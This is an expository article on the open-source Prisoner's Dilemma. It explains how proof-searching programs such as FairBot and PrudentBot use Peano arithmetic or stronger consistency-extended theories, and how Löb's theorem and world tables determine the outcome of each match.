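# How strong a proof system should a cooperating program use? Peano arithmetic and stronger theories in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma

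## The game, the programs and the theories they search

In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are computer programs, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. A program can search for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate and base its own move on the result. The search needs a theory, which is a fixed set of axioms to prove things from. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can prove that many programs cooperate, but it cannot prove that a cautious program would defect against a defector. A designer who needs such a proof has to pick a stronger theory.

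### The Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code

In the ordinary one-shot game, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with Player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
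| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, and reduces the other player's payoff by two. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a game has this structure whenever the temptation to defect alone (3 here) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (2), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0).

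Exchanging source code changes the game, because a player's choice of program can now affect what the opponent does. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found the same solution, a program that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who swaps one of them for any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz later used the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

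CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Critch observes that adding a single comment, which doesn't change what the program does, makes the original defect against the altered version. The same happens when one designer writes in C++ and the other in Python. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, Howard wrote the program in BASIC while McAfee gave it as a formula of recursion theory, so the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other. A designer can add a list of approved opponents, but the list helps only with programs the designer anticipated. This kind of cooperation requires the designers to agree before the game starts.

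A better program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's code to see its move, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a fix in which each program skips the simulation with some small probability, so the chain eventually stops. Alternatively, a program can search for a proof about the opponent's move, since a proof can establish what a program does without running it.

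Two very simple programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, serve as test cases throughout this subject. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever code they receive. The main safety requirement is that a program X be unexploitable, meaning that no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. CliqueBot meets this requirement because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back, and DefectBot meets it because it never cooperates. CooperateBot is as exploitable as a program can be, since it cooperates with every program that defects against it.

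### Peano arithmetic and programs that search it

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, specified so exactly that a machine can check whether a line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of such lines ending in the sentence to be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), which cover zero, the operation of adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA has a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still recognise each one.

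PA can express statements only about numbers, so programs have to be coded as numbers. Program texts, formulas and proofs are all strings of symbols, and a fixed scheme called a Gödel numbering assigns a number to each string. This turns facts about what a program outputs into facts about numbers. Barasz and colleagues treat a player as just an arithmetical formula X with one blank. Filling the blank with the code number of another player Y gives a sentence, written [X(Y) = C]. X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false, so [X(Y) = D] is its negation.

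Proofs have code numbers too, so there is a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, which means that some number codes a PA proof of φ. Levine distinguishes this from "PA ⊢ φ", which also means that PA proves φ but is a statement people make about PA from outside. Because □φ is a formula, it can appear as a line inside a PA proof. The theory of proof-searching programs depends on this, because PA can then use □ to describe the moves of a program that acts on proofs.

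FairBot, for instance, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. As a formula:

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

FairBot belongs to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. Informally, a modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's moves, both against the agent itself and against certain simpler modal agents. The exact definition goes by rank. X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a formula φ, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

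[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C])

where every one of the listed moves stands inside a box somewhere in φ. CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, since φ can be a constant truth or a constant falsehood. FairBot also has rank 0, because it consults only the opponent's move against FairBot. A program that also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot, as PrudentBot does, consults a rank 0 agent and so fits the definition at rank 1.

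Every reference to an opponent's move must sit inside a box, which rules out programs whose moves depend on each other directly. If two programs each matched the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit their descriptions. If one program matched and the other did the opposite, no pair of moves would fit. With the box requirement, each match between modal agents has exactly one outcome. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that provably behave alike, however differently they are written. CliqueBot does not, so it is not a modal agent. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2026 formalisation of the modal agents by Berns in the proof-checking language Lean.

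A modal agent acts on whether a proof of any length exists, a question no ordinary computer can settle in general. LaVictoire and colleagues idealise the agents by treating them as if they could consult an oracle that answers it. The practical counterpart is a program that searches only for proofs up to a certain length.

### Consistency, soundness and stronger theories

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory containing arithmetic is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Logicians write ⊥ for 0 = 1 or any other plain falsehood. "PA is consistent" can therefore be written as a sentence of arithmetic, ¬□⊥.

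Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if every sentence it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Soundness is the property that matters for a program that acts on proofs because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, it guarantees that if the program finds a proof about its opponent's behavior, the opponent will behave as the proof concludes.

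By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. This gives no reason to doubt PA. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction that extends past the whole numbers, and Gödel's theorem implies only that PA cannot reproduce his argument.

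The theorem gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound, which is PA with the added axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because PA does not prove its own consistency. An opponent might search PA for a proof of 0 = 1 and cooperate only if it finds one. It never finds one, so it always defects, but the unsound theory contains a short proof that it cooperates. A program that relied on that proof would cooperate and receive the sucker's payoff.

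Designers use the stronger theories produced by adding the true axiom instead of the false one. PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the consistency of PA+2, and so on, with PA+0 as another name for PA. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the added axiom by proving □⊥, so "PA+1 is consistent" becomes ¬□□⊥. In general, PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom ¬□…□⊥, with n + 1 boxes. Proofs in the stronger theories need no new symbol either. PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, so the behaviour of a program that searches PA+1 can still be described with □.

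Each theory in this sequence is strictly stronger than the one before, because by Gödel's theorem PA+n cannot prove the axiom that PA+(n+1) adds. If PA is sound, every theory in the sequence is sound too. A sound PA is consistent, so the axiom that PA+1 adds is true and PA+1 is sound. The same argument applies at each later step.

### Löb's theorem

One might expect PA to prove, for each sentence φ, that if PA proves φ then φ is true. All these conditionals are in fact true, given that PA is sound. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves hardly any of them. His theorem, in words: if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA already proves φ. In symbols:

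if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ

PA also proves the theorem about itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives that version as □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S" only for sentences S that it already proves. Goodstein's theorem is the true statement that certain sequences of whole numbers, which may at first grow enormously, always come down to 0. PA does not prove this theorem, so it also does not prove that if Goodstein's theorem is provable in PA, then Goodstein's theorem holds.

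Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, meaning that PA has no proof of φ. It also proves that if PA has no proof of φ, adding ¬φ to PA produces no contradiction. PA + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and PA proves φ. In the other direction, Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's by taking φ to be ⊥. The conditional □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so Löb's theorem becomes the claim that if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves 0 = 1.

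Löb's theorem is useful for games between programs because it shows that a theory able to prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. This is why two FairBots can each find a proof that the other cooperates, even though they seem to be waiting for each other.

### Searches that succeed and searches that fail

PA can confirm that a proof search has succeeded. If PA proves φ, then some number codes the proof, and checking this is a finite calculation that PA can carry out. So whenever □φ is true, PA proves □φ.

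Proving that a search for φ fails is harder than proving that it succeeds, because every possible proof has to be ruled out. If the search has a length limit, there are only finitely many candidates and PA can go through them, though Duclaux and colleagues warn that the resulting proof of failure may be longer than the limit. If the search is unlimited, there are infinitely many candidates, and PA does not prove ¬□φ for any φ, even 0 = 1. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including φ, and PA can verify this. So if PA proved that it has no proof of φ, it could conclude that it is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

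DefectBot illustrates the difference. Its code ignores the opponent and returns D, so for every X, PA proves [DefectBot(X) = D]. Anyone who trusts PA will conclude that PA has no proof of [DefectBot(X) = C]. PA does not prove this conclusion, because it proves that the conclusion's negation, □[DefectBot(X) = C], is equivalent to □⊥. PA+1 does prove the conclusion. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out. Barasz and colleagues call this distinction "essential".

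"PA does not think DefectBot cooperates" could mean three things that are easy to confuse. It could mean that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, that PA proves that DefectBot does not cooperate, or that some theory proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The first two are true, and the third requires PA+1.

However, some of PA's proof searches fail without PA+1 being able to prove that they fail. PA+1 does prove that PA has no proof of ¬□⊥, because the argument for Gödel's second theorem can be carried out within PA once consistency is assumed. But it does not prove that PA has no proof of □⊥, a claim written ¬□□⊥. This claim expresses the consistency of PA+1, and proving it takes PA+2.

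This matters for any program that defects because its search finds no proof. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no PA proof that DefectBot will cooperate with it. An observer can find a proof of FairBot's defection by searching PA+1, but not by searching PA.

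## Working out which theory settles a match

Proving a program's move sometimes takes a stronger theory than the one the program searches for proofs, as with FairBot's defection against DefectBot. For modal agents, a short calculation without any proof search gives both programs' moves and the weakest theory that proves each one. For simple programs, it takes only a few lines by hand.

### The world table

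The calculation uses an endless row of hypothetical situations, or worlds, with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every statement about a match is either true or false at each world. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within a single world, so "not φ" holds at a world exactly when φ fails there. A statement with a box in front takes its value from the lower worlds:

□φ holds at world t when φ holds at every world below t.

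World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement holds there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ is false at world 0. The statement □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 onward. In general, ⊥ with n boxes in front holds at worlds 0 to n − 1 and fails at all higher worlds.

We can interpret each world from these values, since ⊥ with k + 1 boxes expresses that PA+k is inconsistent. At world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. In real arithmetic all of these theories are consistent, so no world matches it fully, but each world agrees with it about one more theory than the world before.

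Stronger theories need a second rule. PA+k proves φ exactly when PA proves that φ follows from the strongest axiom of PA+k, which is the negation of ⊥ with k boxes. That axiom is false at worlds 0 to k − 1, so "if the axiom, then φ" holds at those worlds automatically. Only the worlds from k upward can make a difference:

"PA+k proves φ" holds at world t when φ holds at every world from k to t − 1.

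If t is k or less, there are no such worlds and the statement holds automatically.

You can work out a match by writing one row for each program's move and filling in the columns from world 0 upward. If a program also tests how its opponent treats some third program, the match between those two needs its own rows. A modal agent refers to its opponent's moves only inside boxes, so each entry is determined by the columns to its left.

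The moves stop changing after some world. The move that persists is the one the program actually makes, and PA+k proves this if and only if that move appears at every world from k on.

### FairBot against DefectBot and against itself

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot's move against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |

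DefectBot ignores its opponent, so its row is D throughout. FairBot cooperates exactly when □[DefectBot(FairBot) = C] holds. This condition holds automatically at world 0, so FairBot's first entry is C. It fails from world 1 on because DefectBot plays D at world 0, so the rest of FairBot's row is D. Since D persists, FairBot does defect in the actual match. PA+1 proves this because FairBot's entry is D at every world from 1 on, but PA does not because the entry at world 0 is C.

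*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post, uses worlds to settle matches between programs and compares the method to checking an ordinary logical formula with a truth table. The post proves that a variant of FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself. In the comments, its author says they later tried the match against DefectBot and were surprised that the proof of defection needed an assumption of consistency. The table shows that the assumption is needed to exclude world 0.

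Two FairBots, possibly by different designers, give this table:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First FairBot's move | C | C | C | C | C |
| Second FairBot's move | C | C | C | C | C |

Both entries at world 0 are C because both searches succeed there automatically. At world 1 each program cooperates because the other cooperated at world 0, and the same reasoning fills every later column. Since every entry is C, PA itself proves that they cooperate. Löb's theorem gives the same result, but ordinary induction along the row is enough. Because the rows have to start with C, the table rules out mutual defection, which would also fit the informal description "each cooperates if the other does".

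A modal agent's entry at world 0 is the same against every opponent, because all its boxed statements hold there whatever the opponent does. PA cannot prove, for any opponent, that the agent takes the action opposite to that entry. FairBot's entry is C, so proving that it defects against a given opponent always requires a theory stronger than PA.

Participants in the 2013 online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues used this fact to show that no modal agent can get every opponent to cooperate. Their example was UnfairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent defects against it. For a program to get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, PA would have to prove that it cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, so its entry at world 0 would have to be both C and D.

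### Why the table gives the right answer

The table works with formulas built from boxes, while the programs' moves are sentences of arithmetic about proofs. Three results connect them.

The first deals with circular definitions. When two FairBots play, the move p of either one satisfies p ↔ □p, which defines p in terms of itself. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such definitions can always be rewritten without the self-reference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their fixed point theorem, if p occurs in a formula A(p) only inside boxes, there is a formula B that does not contain p and is provably equivalent to A(B). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, so the solution is unique. For instance, the equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥. In the table, p is false at world 0, because □p holds there, and true at every later world, which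 matches the row for ¬□⊥.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to matches, starting with the simplest programs and working up. For each pair of modal agents X and Y, they construct a closed modal formula, which contains only ⊥, logical connectives and boxes, and show that PA proves it equivalent to [X(Y) = C]. The equivalence follows from uniqueness, because X's move and the closed formula satisfy the same equation. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes how to evaluate a match this way, without using any worlds, by substituting one program's formula into the other's, computing the fixed point and checking whether it is true in arithmetic.

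The table also gives the closed formula. A row with C at worlds 0 to n − 1 and D afterwards corresponds to ⊥ preceded by n boxes. FairBot's row against DefectBot has C only at world 0, so its cooperation is equivalent to □⊥, the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

Uniqueness can also show that two definitions describe the same program. The FairBot variant in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* cooperates when PA proves "if PA proves that this program cooperates, its opponent cooperates". With p for the variant's move and q for the opponent's, the rule is

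p ↔ □(□p → q)

whereas FairBot's rule is p ↔ □q. Putting □q in place of p on the right-hand side of the variant's rule gives □(□□q → q). Suppose this holds at world t, so that □□q → q holds at every lower world. At worlds 0 and 1, □□q holds automatically, so q must hold at whichever of them lie below t. At each later world below t, the values of q already found make □□q true, so q must hold there too. Therefore □q holds at t. Conversely, if □q holds at t, then □(□□q → q) clearly does as well. So □q solves the variant's equation, and since the solution is unique, the variant is just FairBot. The author's July 2026 follow-up is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

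The second result relates formulas containing □ to what PA proves. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is a formal system for reasoning about □. It extends propositional logic with Löb's theorem in the form that PA proves about itself, the axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and a rule that whenever A is a theorem, so is □A. GL is sound for PA, meaning that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when □ means provability in PA and sentences of arithmetic replace the letters. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, showing that a formula is a theorem of GL if every such replacement gives a theorem of PA. A closed formula has no letters to replace, so PA proves it exactly when GL does.

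The third result, which Krister Segerberg proved in 1971, is that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every finite tree, where each world sees all the worlds further along its branches and no world sees itself. The world table is a single line with no branches, but this makes no difference for closed formulas. Let the height of a world be the number of steps in the longest path leading onward from it. A world of height t sees at least one world of each smaller height and none of height t or more. The rule for □ therefore gives every closed formula the same value at a world of height t as at world t in the table. Barasz and colleagues mention this reduction to a single line in a footnote, as a folk theorem.

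Together, these results show that PA proves a closed formula exactly when it holds at every world in the table. The rule for PA+k follows.

For closed formulas, a direct argument also shows that failure at a single world prevents a PA proof. Suppose φ fails at world m. World m is the only world where ⊥ with m + 1 boxes holds and ⊥ with m boxes fails, so GL proves that if φ holds, ⊥ with m + 1 boxes implies ⊥ with m boxes. If PA proved φ, it would also prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove ⊥ with m boxes, which is false.

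### Some PA+n settles every match

The moves in a table eventually stop changing. As t increases, □φ requires φ to hold at more worlds, so it can switch from true to false but never back. A closed formula contains only finitely many boxed parts, so its value is fixed from some world n on. PA+n proves the formula if the fixed value is true and its negation if it is false. If PA is sound, so is PA+n, and the fixed value is therefore the formula's actual truth value.

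The comments on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a forum post about updateless decision theory (UDT), call this a folk theorem and note that the logician George Boolos published a proof. LaVictoire and colleagues state the result for their own programs in a footnote: for any pair, some PA+n decides how the two behave against each other.

The same reasoning shows when the calculation can stop. The values at one world of all the boxed statements in the two programs' definitions, and in any side matches they refer to, determine the values of those statements at the next world. If none of them switches between two neighbouring worlds, none will switch later. With N different boxed statements, the table must have settled by world N. The match between FairBot and DefectBot has only one boxed statement, and its table settles at world 1.

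A computer can fill in the table quickly. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, built a Haskell program that computes the outcome of a match between modal agents. The group used it to check the paper's results, and it also helped them find PrudentBot. When Barasz and colleagues announced the paper online in 2013, they reported that their best candidate before they had the Haskell program was an agent called Masquerade, which did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

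Unlike PA, GL is decidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer can test any GL formula using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. The practical difference came up in the 2013 discussion, while a tournament for programs with visible source code was under way. One participant would not have entered a program that searches through proofs, because it would run out of time before finding the ones it needed. They suggested that players could submit modal formulas instead, and the organiser could use worlds to work out the results.

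### A match that needs PA+6

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second test is meant to catch opponents that would cooperate with anyone. In the 2013 online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, someone asked whether an opponent could defeat PrudentBot's analysis, perhaps by making it run forever. The respondent claimed that PrudentBot's output is "always decidable in PA+2".

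PA+2 is enough to settle matches against the best-known opponents. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at every world, but the statement "PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" still holds at worlds 0 and 1, because the rule has no worlds to check there. The statement fails from world 2 on, because CooperateBot cooperates at world 1. PrudentBot's row against CooperateBot is therefore C, C, then D from world 2 on, and PA+2 is the weakest theory that proves PrudentBot defects. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

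The claim fails for other modal agents. Let X be the program that cooperates with an opponent Z exactly when both of these hold:

□[Z(X) = C] and □□□□□⊥

The second condition is the false statement that PA+4 is inconsistent. X therefore never cooperates with anyone, and in practice it behaves exactly like DefectBot. Its table against PrudentBot needs an extra row for how X treats DefectBot:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
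|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □□□□□⊥ | true | true | true | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| X's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| X's move against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's move against X | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

Against DefectBot, X plays C at world 0, where both its conditions hold. It defects at every world from 1 upward, because DefectBot's D at world 0 makes the first condition false. PA+1 therefore proves that X defects against DefectBot, so X passes PrudentBot's second test at every world. PrudentBot's move then depends only on whether PA proves that X cooperates with it.

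From world 0 to world 4, X and PrudentBot cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots, since each has cooperated at all the lower worlds. At world 5, □□□□□⊥ becomes false and X defects. PrudentBot still cooperates there, because it looks only at worlds 0 to 4, where X played C. At world 6 it also looks at world 5, where X defected, so it defects too. In the actual match, both programs defect, and PrudentBot avoids the sucker's payoff. PA+5 is the weakest theory that proves X's defection, and PA+6 is the weakest that proves PrudentBot's. PA+2 cannot settle PrudentBot's move, because PrudentBot plays C at worlds 2 to 5 and D from world 6 on.

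This match also shows why the stopping rule depends on boxed statements rather than moves. Both programs play C for five worlds in a row, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that they cooperate. But during those worlds, the statements □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are still switching to false one at a time.

If X's second condition has n boxes, for any n from 1 up, PrudentBot plays C at worlds 0 to n and D afterwards, so proving that it defects requires PA+(n+1). For each of PrudentBot's matches with modal agents, some theory in the sequence settles the outcome, but no single theory settles them all, even though PrudentBot never searches for proofs beyond PA+1.

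Programs that are not modal agents may have no settling theory. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program whose move depends on whether PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω is PA plus all the consistency axioms in the sequence. None of the theories PA+n can prove what that program does.

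## Choosing the theory that looks for cooperation

FairBot's only test is a search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so its designer has only one theory to choose. FairBot can defect against an opponent willing to cooperate if the theory proves too little, and it can cooperate with a defector if the theory proves falsehoods. PA causes the first problem less often than one might expect, and it avoids the second if it is sound.

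### How two FairBots find their proofs

The idea goes back to Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), he asked what happens when two programs each cooperate exactly when they find a proof that both will make the same move. The programs could use different proof systems and have different limits on proof length. Slepnev thought he could prove that they would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the logic for only four days.

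The forum post *Is there only one FairBot* points out that Slepnev's rule is equivalent to FairBot's. The two programs have the same row in the world table. Slepnev's program plays C as long as the opponent has played C at every lower world, so their moves match until the opponent first plays D. The program still plays C at that world, and because the moves now differ, it defects at every later world.

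Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the proof that two FairBots cooperate. They present it for two separately written FairBots, so the proof doesn't require the programs to be identical. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and PA can confirm this from the code.
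2. PA therefore proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Barasz and colleagues call this a "Löbian circle". Since PA proves both sentences, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The proof uses only the part of FairBot's definition that makes it cooperate when it finds a proof. The other part, which makes it defect when it finds none, protects it from exploitation and makes the pair an equilibrium. A designer who replaced one FairBot with another program could get more than 2 only if that program defected while the remaining FairBot cooperated, which can't happen if PA is sound.

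The five-line proof does not work for mutual defection, though mutual defection can seem just as plausible as mutual cooperation. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a forum post from 2026, describes a "circle of suspicion" in which each player defects because the other might. For defection, the proof's first line would have to be that if PA proves the first FairBot defects, the second defects too. But the second FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that the first cooperates. A proof that the first defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA does not prove its own consistency.

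Logic can support mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues trace FairBot's tendency towards cooperation to its "positive criterion for action", meaning that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Suppose instead that two programs each defect exactly when PA proves that the other defects. The five lines remain valid with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so PA proves that both defect.

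*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* also gives a proof of cooperation that does not use Löb's theorem. In the post's terms, a player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent will not betray it. This player is the FairBot variant from *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, and that variant is the same program as FairBot.

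Let P and Q be two fair players in this sense. If PA proves that P cooperates, it also proves that P does not betray Q, so Q cooperates. Q therefore never betrays P, since that would mean defecting when PA proves that P cooperates. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that Q will not betray P, and P cooperates. The same argument with P and Q swapped shows that Q cooperates. Löb's theorem is still needed to show that this definition of fairness agrees with the original one.

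### FairBots that search different theories

Designers who have never spoken to each other may choose different theories. Barasz and colleagues show that their FairBots will still cooperate if the two theories share a suitable common part, a theory S that meets three conditions:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Everything S proves, both of the FairBots' theories also prove.
- S proves that the second condition holds.

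PA can serve as S whenever both designers start from PA and add axioms. Suppose the first FairBot searches T₁ and the second searches T₂. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, then T₁ proves that the second cooperates and T₂ proves that the first does, so both cooperate. By the third condition, PA can prove this implication. It follows by Löb's theorem that PA proves that both cooperate. FairBots that search PA, PA+1 and PA+100 therefore cooperate with one another.

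The two theories don't even have to be compatible. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that searches PA+1 and another that searches PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" (□⊥). Each theory refutes the other's added axiom, so a theory with both axioms would be inconsistent.

The world table needs a rule for the second theory, PA+¬Con(PA), which proves φ exactly when PA proves □⊥ → φ. Since □⊥ holds only at world 0, φ matters only there. "PA+¬Con(PA) proves φ" therefore holds automatically at world 0, and at any later world if φ holds at world 0.

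| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move of the FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) | C | C | C | C | C |
| Move of the FairBot over PA+1 | C | C | C | C | C |

Both entries at world 0 are automatically C. From world 1 on, the first program cooperates because the second played C at world 0. The second program ignores world 0, so it has nothing to check at world 1 and cooperates there. From world 2 on, it cooperates because every entry it checks in the first program's row is C. Every entry in both rows is therefore C, so PA proves, without using either of the conflicting axioms, that both programs cooperate.

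Slepnev's 2012 draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, describes a set of programs in which any two members cooperate and form an equilibrium. The draft fixes a theory T that contains PA. A program belongs to the set if it never cooperates with a defector and T has a short proof that the program cooperates whenever T proves, within a longer length limit, that both players make the same move. The set includes different implementations of the same algorithm, and also programs that search theories stronger than T, because those programs accept T's proofs too.

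### Why PA is usually strong enough

Even a FairBot that searches only for proofs in PA can recognise cooperation by opponents that use much stronger theories. Suppose an opponent cooperates exactly when it finds a PA+100 proof of a certain sentence. If it cooperates, such a proof exists, and PA can confirm that the proof follows PA+100's rules, even if PA can't prove the sentence itself or PA+100's extra axioms. PA therefore proves that the opponent cooperates.

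The same argument applies to an opponent that must find several proofs, or any one of several, before it cooperates. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates if it finds one proof in PA and another in PA+1, so whenever it cooperates, PA proves that it does. Against such opponents, a stronger theory doesn't let FairBot prove any cooperation that it couldn't prove in PA. The exceptions are opponents that cooperate only if some search fails, because proving that the search fails can require a stronger theory.

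In the online discussion after Barasz and colleagues announced their paper in 2013, one participant worried that insisting on proof would in practice mean defecting against anyone much smarter. Another replied by describing a variant of FairBot that alternates between looking for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that its opponent defects, using stronger and stronger theories up to a high limit. Predicting this variant's move against every opponent would take a very strong theory. But the variant acts on the first proof it finds, so the original FairBot can prove that the variant cooperates with it, and the two cooperate.

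A stronger theory can also leave you worse off, because your opponent reads your code and may respond to the change. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with a FairBot that searches PA but defects against one that searches PA+1. It is a counterexample to Slepnev's claim, made three years earlier in the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, that strengthening your proof system never leaves you worse off if your opponent stays the same.

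The reason is in how each FairBot treats DefectBot:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot over PA+1 against DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D |

PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so the opponent's row must be D at every world from 1 on. The FairBot over PA+1 plays C at world 1, because "PA+1 proves φ" holds automatically there. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, the FairBot also defects, and each gets 1. A FairBot over PA would have got 2.

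A comment on *Is there only one FairBot* describes the same problem for a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves the opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with itself and, if PA is sound, never cooperates with a defector. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PrudentBot could cooperate only if PA+1 proved its own consistency. The program is different from the FairBot over PA+1, but the two behave the same way against DefectBot.

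### Soundness and the sucker's payoff

FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on its theory being sound. LaVictoire and colleagues explicitly assume that PA is sound when they show that FairBot is unexploitable.

FairBot's own theory generally cannot prove that FairBot is safe. In 2010, a commenter asked Slepnev how his program would handle Defection Rock, an opponent that always defects. Slepnev answered that the program must defect if its proof checker is correct, because it would cooperate only after finding a proof that its move matched the rock's, and any such proof would be wrong. People outside the game can reason this way, but the program's theory cannot reach the same conclusion, because it does not prove that its own proofs are reliable.

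Let Q be the sentence "the opponent cooperates with FairBot", and let □Q mean that PA proves Q. FairBot cooperates exactly when □Q holds, so it is safe in that match if □Q → Q is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □Q → Q only if it proves Q. So PA can prove FairBot's safety only against opponents that PA proves will cooperate.

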